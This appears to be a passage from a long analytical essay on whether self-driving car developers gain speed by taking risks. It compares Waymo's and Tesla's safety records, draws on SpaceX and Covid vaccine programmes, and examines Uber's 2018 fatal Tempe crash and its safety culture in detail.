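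With a safety driver in the car, engineers can see what the software decides and most of what results. When the driver takes over, they can use the recording to work out what the car would have done next, which Kalra and Paddock describe as normal practice. California requires companies to report these takeovers. The California DMV says cars with testing permits drove more than nine million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025.

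Templeton believes that a good safety driver can keep even a very erratic car safe, and he compares the job to using cruise control, which can't steer or detect a red light. But supervision may get harder as the software improves, because a car that makes a mistake only every few months doesn't keep its driver alert the way one that makes a mistake every few minutes does. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 happened with a safety driver at the wheel.

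Very little of what a developer needs to learn seems to require testing without a safety driver. The exceptions are how passengers behave on their own, how remote staff cope when a car gets stuck, and how often the car would crash if nobody stepped in. The developer can find most driving faults earlier, while a safety driver is still aboard.

Safety drivers eventually become too expensive as test mileage grows. Supervising the 275 million miles in the formula would take 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. At an invented rate of $40 an hour, that would cost $440 million, which a rich company could pay. Supervising 11 billion miles would cost $17.6 billion. A developer can therefore pay for safety drivers instead of taking more risk while finding faults, and perhaps during the first statistical check, but not for the final proof that the car kills fewer people. Templeton also warns that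 limiting development to very rich companies would probably slow it overall.

### Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. By 2015 its 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, almost always with trained operators ready to take over. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The company tests each new version of its software against set criteria before release. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

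Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It claims they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 percent figure compares about three crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo also claims 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

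Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance the formula gives for deaths, but this doesn't prove that its cars kill fewer people. The formula works only for a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

The company also chose the comparison, which matters because human crash figures are incomplete. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, and many drive older cars. But in an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

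Researchers at the insurers' institute, IIHS, made their own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own injury figure. Police-reportable crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines* limits its conclusions to the vehicles it covers and warns that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

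Those conclusions are specific to particular roads as well as particular cars. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, from which California barred its driverless cars in November 2026, and covers cities with hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so a record built up over years may not describe the car on the road today. Waymo replies that the newest miles count most because the fleet has grown so much. The newest miles do count most in the average, but one bad new release could do harm long before the total reflected it.

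Good results can become an argument for moving faster. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2025 blog post, quotes a neurosurgeon who points out that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The post also quotes an author who objects that regulators would halt a drug trial after as many deaths as self-driving cars have caused. That objection is weak as it stands, because doctors judge a trial by whether more people die with the treatment than without it. The neurosurgeon's comparison is better, but it supports a wider rollout only of cars like those tested, on similar roads, because one company's successful drug trial doesn't justify selling another company's drug.

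Waymo's history shows that a developer can build a large driverless service without first deploying a car that is much worse than a human driver. But its public service in Phoenix opened 11 years after the project began, and nobody knows how much sooner a company that took more risk could have opened one.

### Tesla

Tesla sells its driver-assistance software to the public. The more advanced version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and makes turns, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Because customers supervise the software in their own cars, Tesla gets far more miles than any test fleet could provide. *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, which seems to date from early 2026, reports 8.2 billion miles, over three billion of them in cities. The 8.2 billion miles are about 30 times Waymo's driverless total.

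Tesla's customers do the work of safety drivers without the training, and without an employer who checks whether they are paying attention. IIHS warns that supervising this kind of system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. An NHTSA investigation of Autopilot that closed in April 2024 identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three later fatal crashes in the United States in which a report listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. That doesn't mean the software caused the crashes, and Tesla's redactions make it difficult for outsiders to find out whether it did.

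Tesla claims that cars using Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than human drivers, most recently nine times fewer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, disputes this. By its count, 950 crashes set off an airbag in Teslas with driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. Such crashes rose 186 percent in cities and 160 percent on highways from the year before. It argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of the total, which would raise the crash rate even if the software had not got worse. Neither side's figures can show how the software would do alone, because they cover a person and a computer driving together.

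In June 2025, Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is harsh on Tesla because the robotaxi reports include bumps at one or two miles per hour that a human driver would probably never report.

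The service's mileage grew quickly in 2026. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By mid-October, it claimed over 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. If both totals count the same kind of driving, almost nine-tenths of it took place in the last three months. The October total is still little more than 1 percent of Waymo's total to June.

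Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, 3.11 million miles without an injury would give about 91 percent confidence that Tesla's driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. This uses the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The result is encouraging, but for deaths the same distance gives only about 3 percent confidence. The record also can't show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer, because a fleet with Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have about a one-in-eight chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

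Tesla's driverless miles are also easier than average. By autumn NHTSA had 43 crash reports involving its robotaxis, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. The highest speed was 29 miles per hour, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Four of the reports involve the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin. Those four crashes all happened at 5 miles per hour or less and caused no injuries, and in two of them another vehicle hit the Cybercab.

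Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers at higher speeds in other cities. These test cars had four more crashes in September 2026, one at 53 miles per hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of the four caused minor injuries. The claim of no injuries in 3.11 million miles excludes these cars and all miles driven with a monitor.

Remote operators also complicate the count, because "driverless" means something slightly different at Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car remotely, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports five collisions that happened after they had taken control. Waymo says its remote staff give the car advice, which it can reject, but do not drive it.

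### What the comparison cannot show

Tesla collected about 30 times as many miles as Waymo but opened a driverless service five years later. This is evidence against the simplest argument for taking more risk, which is that the company that drives the most miles earliest will finish first.

It is weak evidence about anything more specific, because the companies use different sensors. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's sensors cost more per car but give the software more information, and this might explain the whole difference in dates. Waymo also started years earlier, with a rich parent company that didn't need to sell cars to pay for the research.

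Waymo and Tesla also have different aims. Waymo prepares one city at a time, whereas Tesla wants software that can drive almost anywhere, in cars it already mass-produces. If Tesla succeeds, it could add driverless cars much faster than Waymo and reach widespread use first, despite its late start. The miles driven by its customers might then prove more useful than they seem in 2026.

Engineers also learn more from some miles than from others. A safety driver who works for Waymo can tell them what went wrong the same afternoon. When a Tesla customer switches the software off, it doesn't necessarily mean the software made a mistake, because the driver may just have wanted to stop somewhere. Many of Tesla's miles are also on highways, where new situations are rare.

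The comparison also can't isolate the effect of taking more risk, because two companies are too few to separate it from the other causes. Tesla accepted more risk by relying on untrained supervisors, but nobody has run the same programme, with the same cameras and mileage, under trained ones. Most of Tesla's customers would have driven anyway, so some of the miles added little danger and some may have been safer than ordinary driving.

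### Rockets that fly without people

Some developers have moved quickly by arranging tests so that a failure mostly destroys equipment. SpaceX did this when it learned to land the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket for reuse. By the time the stage came down, it had already done the work the customer paid for, and other companies let theirs fall into the sea. SpaceX tried to land stages on an empty platform in the ocean, lost several in explosions in 2015, and first succeeded that December, on land. Each failure gave the engineers data from a real flight and put hardly anyone in danger.

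The same approach protected the astronauts who later flew on its Dragon capsule. In April 2019, a capsule exploded during a ground test with nobody aboard. Engineers traced the explosion to a leak through a valve and replaced the part with one that couldn't leak in the same way. A Dragon carried two astronauts to the International Space Station 13 months after the explosion.

SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, shows the limits. On its first full flight, in April 2023, the engines broke up the concrete under the launch pad and scattered debris over hundreds of acres of the Texas coast. SpaceX had chosen to launch without the water-cooled steel plate it later installed under the pad. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship didn't fly again for seven months. In January and March 2025, two Starships broke up over the Atlantic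 and the Caribbean. Nobody was on board, but the debris could have endangered people elsewhere, and airliners had to wait or change course to avoid it.

Carmakers can copy the method only in part. A rocket company can clear people out of the area below a launch because it doesn't need them there to test an engine. A self-driving car has to learn how real pedestrians and drivers behave, so at some point it must drive among them. Closed tracks and simulation keep bystanders out of danger, as the empty ocean does for a rocket test. On public roads, the closest substitute is a safety driver.

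### Vaccines made before approval

The American Covid vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, saved time by taking financial risks. Manufacturers filled vials while the trials continued, so the first deliveries could leave within days of authorisation. The regulator authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December, about seven months after the government announced the programme. Pfizer's trial included about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000, and the regulator had asked for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose.

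Some of the money spent on early production was lost. Workers at a Baltimore factory contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from another company's vaccine, ruining enough material for 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the mistake before anyone received any of the contaminated vaccine. Early production can therefore create its own hazards, and the risk stays purely financial only if the manufacturer keeps its inspections.

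The trials also finished quickly because Covid was so common. Pfizer's main result came from 170 people who caught it, 162 of whom had received the placebo. Thousands of volunteers produced that many cases in a few months. If infection had been as rare as a fatal car crash is per mile, the trial would have needed far more people or far more time, however much money the government spent.

For rare side effects, the vaccines posed the same statistical problem as self-driving cars. In April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six of about 6.8 million recipients developed a dangerous kind of blood clot. At that rate, by the mileage formula with people in place of miles, a trial would need about 3.4 million volunteers, more than any trial enrolls, for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Doctors found the clots because millions of people had received the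 vaccine and doctors were watching for side effects after approval.

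## How careless engineering loses time

Uber lost time to rework and a stoppage after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Investigators published an unusually full record of the crash, which shows which shortcuts mattered and how long the fixes took.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software. Just before 10 p.m. it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. The road was dry and had street lights. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle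 across it from the left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, predicted no path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
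| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, too late to steer around, and began a one-second wait |
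| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Ended the wait, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Switched off when the safety driver took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. But whenever the software reclassified her, it started tracking her as a new object and ignored where she had been. Without that history, it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road, and treated her as either standing still or travelling along her lane like ordinary traffic.

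The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It predicted where things would go partly by assigning them goals, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in that lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

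The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, by which time Uber's rules for emergencies applied. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the software didn't alert the driver that the wait had begun. Afterwards it braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

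These rules drew a lot of criticism, but they probably mattered less to the outcome than the lost history. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began. Braking at 0.71 g from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more, so the software needed to act seconds earlier.

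The safety driver was the last safeguard. Phone records show she was streaming a television programme, and the car's inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

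Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also tested the standard car on a closed track, where it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

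Chance also affected when the crash happened. Herzberg stepped out in front of an approaching car, possibly because she had taken methamphetamine, and that stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. But Uber should have expected its car to eventually meet someone the software couldn't handle. It trained its safety drivers to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they encountered such people routinely.

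### How suppressing false alarms hides a fault

Uber told investigators that it introduced the one-second wait because it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there. A car that brakes hard for no reason can injure its occupants or cause the driver behind to hit it. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking.

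Engineers have to choose how confident a self-driving car's software must be that something is in the way before the car brakes. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton gives the example of a cloud of leaves that might be a pedestrian. A cautious car brakes for the leaves. Engineers can make the ride smoother by requiring more confidence, but the car will then also brake for fewer real pedestrians. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they have to improve the software's ability to tell leaves from people, which takes much longer than changing a setting.

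Press reports suggest that Uber chose the smoother ride. *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018) relays a report in The Information that the software dismissed objects in the car's path too readily. Employees told Business Insider that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive on a planned demonstration ride. The NTSB later described the braking rules more exactly than either report, and gave false alarms as the reason for the wait before braking.

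Suppressing the reaction makes testing less informative. When a car brakes hard for a shadow, the safety driver notices and records it, and an engineer has a reason to find out why the software detected an obstacle. If the software waits a second and the obstacle disappears, the car doesn't react and the driver has nothing to report, but the perception fault remains. The wait also delays the response to a real person, but a test drive shows this only when someone is in the way.

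This explanation of how the fault survived is an inference, because the investigators didn't establish that the wait caused Uber's engineers to miss the problem. The car's recordings still contained every change of classification, so an engineer who searched for them could have found them, but the wait removed the most obvious prompt to search. The NTSB also accepted that a short wait may be technically reasonable in unfinished software that makes mistakes. It objected that Uber had combined the wait with a rule against braking when braking could only soften a crash, while removing other protections.

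Uber's experience on the route is strong evidence that a company doesn't necessarily learn more by driving more. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles if every run was a full lap. The cars had ample opportunity to meet people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber knew that people did this and covered it in its own training course, yet its software's predictions didn't allow for it. More miles would have added more examples of a problem the company already knew about.

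Uber also had plenty of other faults to work on. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* cites a New York Times investigation which found that Uber's cars were failing to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Even a car that met the target would need help almost once a lap on the Tempe route. Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions, but BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* explained in 2017 why the two figures aren't comparable: Waymo's published count left out many thousands of routine switches back to human control.

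### Did the shortcuts save any time?

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer at Google, discussed the investigation in *Uber Self-Driving Crash*. He thought that a team is not ready to test on public roads if its software gives so many false alarms that it needs a one-second wait. He compared Uber's approach to getting a program working with a quick hack, which is normal in much of the software industry but dangerous where failures kill people. He therefore concluded that Uber's recklessness did not help. He disclosed his employer's link to Waymo, a competitor of Uber.

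Kaufman's technical criticisms mostly match the official findings. He was less sure of his criticism that the software acted only on each object's most likely path. The NTSB found that the software generated several possible paths for each object, but the agency didn't explain in detail how the software weighed them. Kaufman also didn't calculate how much time Uber's shortcuts saved or lost, so his claim about timing needs separate evidence. The repairs Uber made after the crash provide some.

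Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By September 2018 it had software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and that accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber ran the crash data through this version and reported that it would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking more than four seconds before it. By December, when road tests resumed, the company had also removed the one-second wait, let the car brake to make a crash less severe, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

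These repairs took six to nine months, while Uber was also reviewing its whole programme. The shortcuts can't have saved much more time than that, because Uber needed working pedestrian prediction before it could carry the public without a safety driver. It had only postponed the work, which it then had to do while its fleet was off the road. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash. The report doesn't list them, but if they included fixes for the pedestrian faults, Uber was testing at 45 mph at night while it waited for repairs it knew it needed.

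The evidence is limited because the simulation was Uber's own and replayed a crash that its engineers had already studied. Uber also told investigators that removing the wait had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A slow car has more time to check a doubtful object before it has to brake hard. The result suggests that Uber could have done without the wait by testing at lower speeds, but it doesn't show that the repaired software would have worked well at 45 mph.

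Templeton partly defended Uber's braking rules in January 2019, ten months before the final report, in comments below *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He argued that neither safety drivers nor the public will tolerate a car that brakes violently for nothing every 15 minutes, and that nobody can test such a car. He therefore considered it almost right to limit the hardest braking, provided the car also sounds a loud alert and brakes gently to get the driver's attention. His defense assumes that a good safety driver can keep even an erratic car safe, but he added that it is fatal to test one with a driver who is watching television.

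An anonymous reader replied that the public won't tolerate killing pedestrians either, and that Uber should have fixed both problems before testing on roads. The reader also suggested a compromise in which the car would brake hard for anything at least the size of a toddler and respond more mildly to smaller objects. This might have worked in Herzberg's case, since the sensors easily detected large objects, but the reader admitted that it would still have produced some false alarms.

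Templeton is right about the immediate danger. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly, despite the faults in the software. A driver who is watching a phone also makes the test less useful, because near misses can go unreported.

But Uber didn't meet his conditions. The software gave no alert when the wait began and sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to react. About five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, while Cruise, according to Fortune (2019), used two. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

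Templeton's defence also depends on the driver staying alert. Research cited by the NTSB confirms that this is harder when an automated system rarely fails. The Tempe driver had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her performance. A company can't rely on hiring diligent people. It also has to check on them, limit their shifts and give them a second observer, as Uber did after the crash. With those measures, testing an erratic prototype can be safe. Even then, Templeton's argument justifies only the testing and gives no reason to delay repairing the software, since each suppressed fault must still be fixed before the driver can leave the car.

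### AstraZeneca's vaccine trials

Mistakes in running a trial can also delay a product that works. The vaccine that Oxford University developed with the drug company AstraZeneca was a leading candidate against Covid in the summer of 2020. Britain authorised it on 30 December that year, and other countries went on to use it in very large quantities, but the United States never authorised it. Several things went wrong, and only some of them were anyone's fault.

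The first was a dosing error in the British trial. Oxford's researchers and the Italian company that made one batch of the vaccine measured its strength differently. Oxford's method gave a higher reading because an ingredient in the vaccine interfered with it. The researchers relied on their own reading and reduced the volume of each injection, so some volunteers received about half the intended first dose. The team noticed after the volunteers had milder side effects than expected, and the British regulator allowed the trial to continue with the half-dose group included. The interference was subtle, but the two readings differed by a factor of about two, which was a warning. Resolving the disagreement before injecting anyone would have avoided the problem.

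The error then made the results hard to interpret. In November 2020, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 62 percent effective in people who had received two full doses and 90 percent effective in those who had received a half dose first. It combined the two regimens into an average of 70 percent. The half-dose group had fewer than 3,000 people and nobody over 55, which the company didn't mention in its announcement. Later analysis suggested that a longer gap between doses explained much of this group's better result. The confusion damaged confidence in the vaccine but probably caused little delay in Britain, which authorised it five weeks later.

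The American trial lost time for a different reason. On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. An illness like this can appear by chance among thousands of volunteers, and a careful company should pause to investigate. The British trial resumed after six days. The American one, which had only just begun, resumed on 23 October, after 47 days. In December, The New York Times reported that the company had been slow to give the American regulator evidence that the vaccine wasn't responsible. The regulator also decided for itself how much evidence it needed, so we can't tell how many of the extra 41 days were due to AstraZeneca's conduct.

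AstraZeneca announced the American results on 22 March 2021, reporting that the vaccine was 79 percent effective. Within a day, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published a warning from the trial's independent monitoring board that the company might have used outdated information. Two days later, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 percent. The vaccine clearly worked at either figure, so the company had lost trust needlessly over a small difference. The correction took only days because the newer data already existed.

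By then, bad luck had made authorisation harder. European doctors were reporting a dangerous kind of blood clot in recipients, too rare for a trial of about 32,000 people to detect reliably. The United States also had three other authorised vaccines and little need for a fourth. If the American trial had never paused and everything else had run at the same pace, the results would have come in early February, before the third of those vaccines was authorised and before the concern about clots arose. That might have been early enough for AstraZeneca to get authorisation, but nobody can know. The company gave up seeking it in November 2022.

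AstraZeneca's case is weaker evidence about shortcuts than the Tempe crash is. The company's errors look more like disorder under pressure than a decision to leave out a safety measure, and the longest delay began with an illness that the company didn't cause. The errors also delayed AstraZeneca's vaccine in the United States far more than they delayed vaccination, and Americans lost little protection because they could get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine instead.

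### Software teams that are both fast and reliable

For more than a decade, DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed people on ordinary software teams and repeatedly found that the teams that release fastest also tend to have fewer failures. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measures reliability by the share of releases that cause a failure needing repair and by how quickly the team recovers.

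In DORA's 2024 survey, the top group could release whenever it wanted, got changes to users in less than a day, and had failures in about 5 percent of releases. The slowest group released at most once a month and had failures in about 40 percent. The usual explanation is that fast teams make small changes and test them automatically. A small change contains fewer mistakes, and when it does fail, engineers know where to look, while teams that release twice a year have to search through months of work.

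Even in that survey, speed and reliability didn't always go together. The second-fastest group had failures in about 20 percent of its releases, twice the rate of the next-fastest group.

DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers focused on AI-assisted software development, and about 90 percent of respondents used AI at work. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery in 2025, but with slightly slower delivery in 2024. In both years it was associated with less stable software. DORA's researchers concluded that AI amplifies what a team already does, so a team with good automated tests gains more from it. This looks like the tradeoff Uber made, but in a much less dangerous setting. Producing code faster saves time only if the team can also find the extra mistakes before they cause rework.

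The DORA findings make it hard to argue that careful engineering is slow in general, but they are weak evidence that a self-driving company would finish sooner by being more careful. The surveys rely on what people report about their own teams, and people on a successful team may rate everything about it highly. Skill, money or a simple product could make a team both fast and reliable. The cause may also run the other way, because a team with few failures spends less time on repairs and has more left for releases.

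Ordinary software failures are also much easier to learn from than fatal crashes. A team that releases 100 changes a year, 5 percent of which fail, has five failures a year to learn from and can usually undo each bad release within hours. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, and a fault that causes one every ten million miles may not show up in a company's release statistics. Developers of cars and medical devices therefore have to do slow checks that a website team can reasonably skip, such as looking for hazards that have not yet caused a failure. The time spent on those checks would count as slower delivery under DORA's measures, which don't include the deaths prevented.

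## How organisational attitudes affect safety and pace

A company's safety culture consists of the habits and incentives that determine how it treats warnings and hazards. Whether the company carries out slow safety checks and acts on the results depends on this culture. Two prominent figures in the early self-driving industry disagreed about how cautious that culture should be.

### Levandowski and Krafcik

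Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car programme, left in early 2016 to found a self-driving truck company. Uber bought the company within months, and he led Uber's self-driving unit until Uber removed him in 2017. He told Charles Duhigg, for a 2018 New Yorker profile, that if your job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* quotes a passage in which he argued that it is always safer to leave the car in the driveway, but that you then never learn from a real mistake.

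Levandowski's principle is right if taken literally. Testing on a public road carries some danger even with a very good safety driver, so a company that put safety above everything else would never do it, and its cars would learn nothing from real traffic. Every developer therefore accepts some danger in exchange for progress. But the principle doesn't specify how much danger to accept or who should decide. A company can limit the danger to the public and then work as fast as it can within that limit.

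When Waymo sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, Waymo's head, John Krafcik, testified that Levandowski had vehemently opposed redundant steering and brakes, meaning a second system that takes over if the first one fails. He said the two men had "different points of view on safety", according to Jeong in *Uber's former head of self-driving cars put safety second*. Krafcik was not a neutral witness, as he had come to regard Levandowski as an enemy by his own testimony on 5 February 2018, which Transport Topics reported in *Waymo, Uber Trade Barbs in Court Over Trade-Secret Theft Suit*.

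But Levandowski's own words support Krafcik's account. In January 2016 he wrote to Google's Larry Page that the team needed better software, not redundant brakes and steering. To get that software faster, he wanted Google to deploy its first 1,000 cars as soon as possible.

Leaving out a second braking system makes some sense for a test car with a safety driver, who can still press the brake pedal if the computer loses control of the brakes. The second system also wouldn't help the software learn to recognise pedestrians. But a driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so the developer must fit the second system before removing the driver. Leaving it out at first mostly postpones the work. It brings driverless service sooner only if building the hardware would have delayed the software, and a rich company can pay separate teams to do both at once.

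### How a chosen risk becomes an unmeasured one

A company takes a risk deliberately when it estimates the danger, sets a limit and checks that staff stay within it. If staff bypass the limit or managers stop checking, the company no longer knows how much risk it is taking.

Duhigg's profile alleges that Levandowski changed the software in Google's test cars so they could take routes that were otherwise off limits, according to Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case*. On one such drive, a near-collision sent another car spinning into the freeway median, and Levandowski's passenger suffered a serious back injury. Levandowski emailed colleagues a video and later defended the incident as an invaluable source of data, KQED reports. The video may well have been useful, but an engineer who bypasses a limit on his own authority prevents his colleagues from judging whether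 the data is worth the danger.

Managers at Uber rarely checked whether drivers followed the rules. The company banned safety drivers from using phones and had cameras inside its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors usually looked at recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so Uber couldn't know how many other drivers were breaking the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe driver before her car killed Elaine Herzberg. Earlier on that trip, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

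Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety, so the person running the tests had to judge whether they were too dangerous. Uber rarely enforced its drug-testing policy. It never tested the Tempe driver, even after the crash, although the NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her.

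Uber weakened supervision further in September and October 2017, when it cut its test crews from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. This let Uber run more test cars with the same staff. The NTSB objected that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The driver also no longer had a colleague who could spot a hazard or notice that the driver wasn't paying attention.

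The second person would not have cost Uber much. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe. Hiring another 254 would have cost about $20 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours at an assumed rate of $40 an hour. That would have added about 3 percent to the unit's spending, which unnamed sources told Business Insider was $600 million a year. Recruiting the extra drivers would also have taken time, but training took only about three weeks.

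Uber also had little use for the extra miles, because its software team leaders were already hearing about hundreds of problems every week, employees told Business Insider.

### Pressure and warnings at Uber

Most of what is known about why Uber took these risks comes from unnamed people. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. The employees said the unit's leaders feared Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, might close the programme, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride around April 2018. Autofile also describes the planned ride, relaying a New York Times investigation based on company documents and two unnamed people. It adds that staff were under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of the year.

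The evidence that this pressure caused the braking restrictions is weaker. In November 2017, a product document seen by Business Insider included a request for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. The timing suggests a connection, but the reason the engineers gave was the danger to other drivers. Some employees blamed the demonstration and others blamed poor communication between teams, and both explanations could be true.

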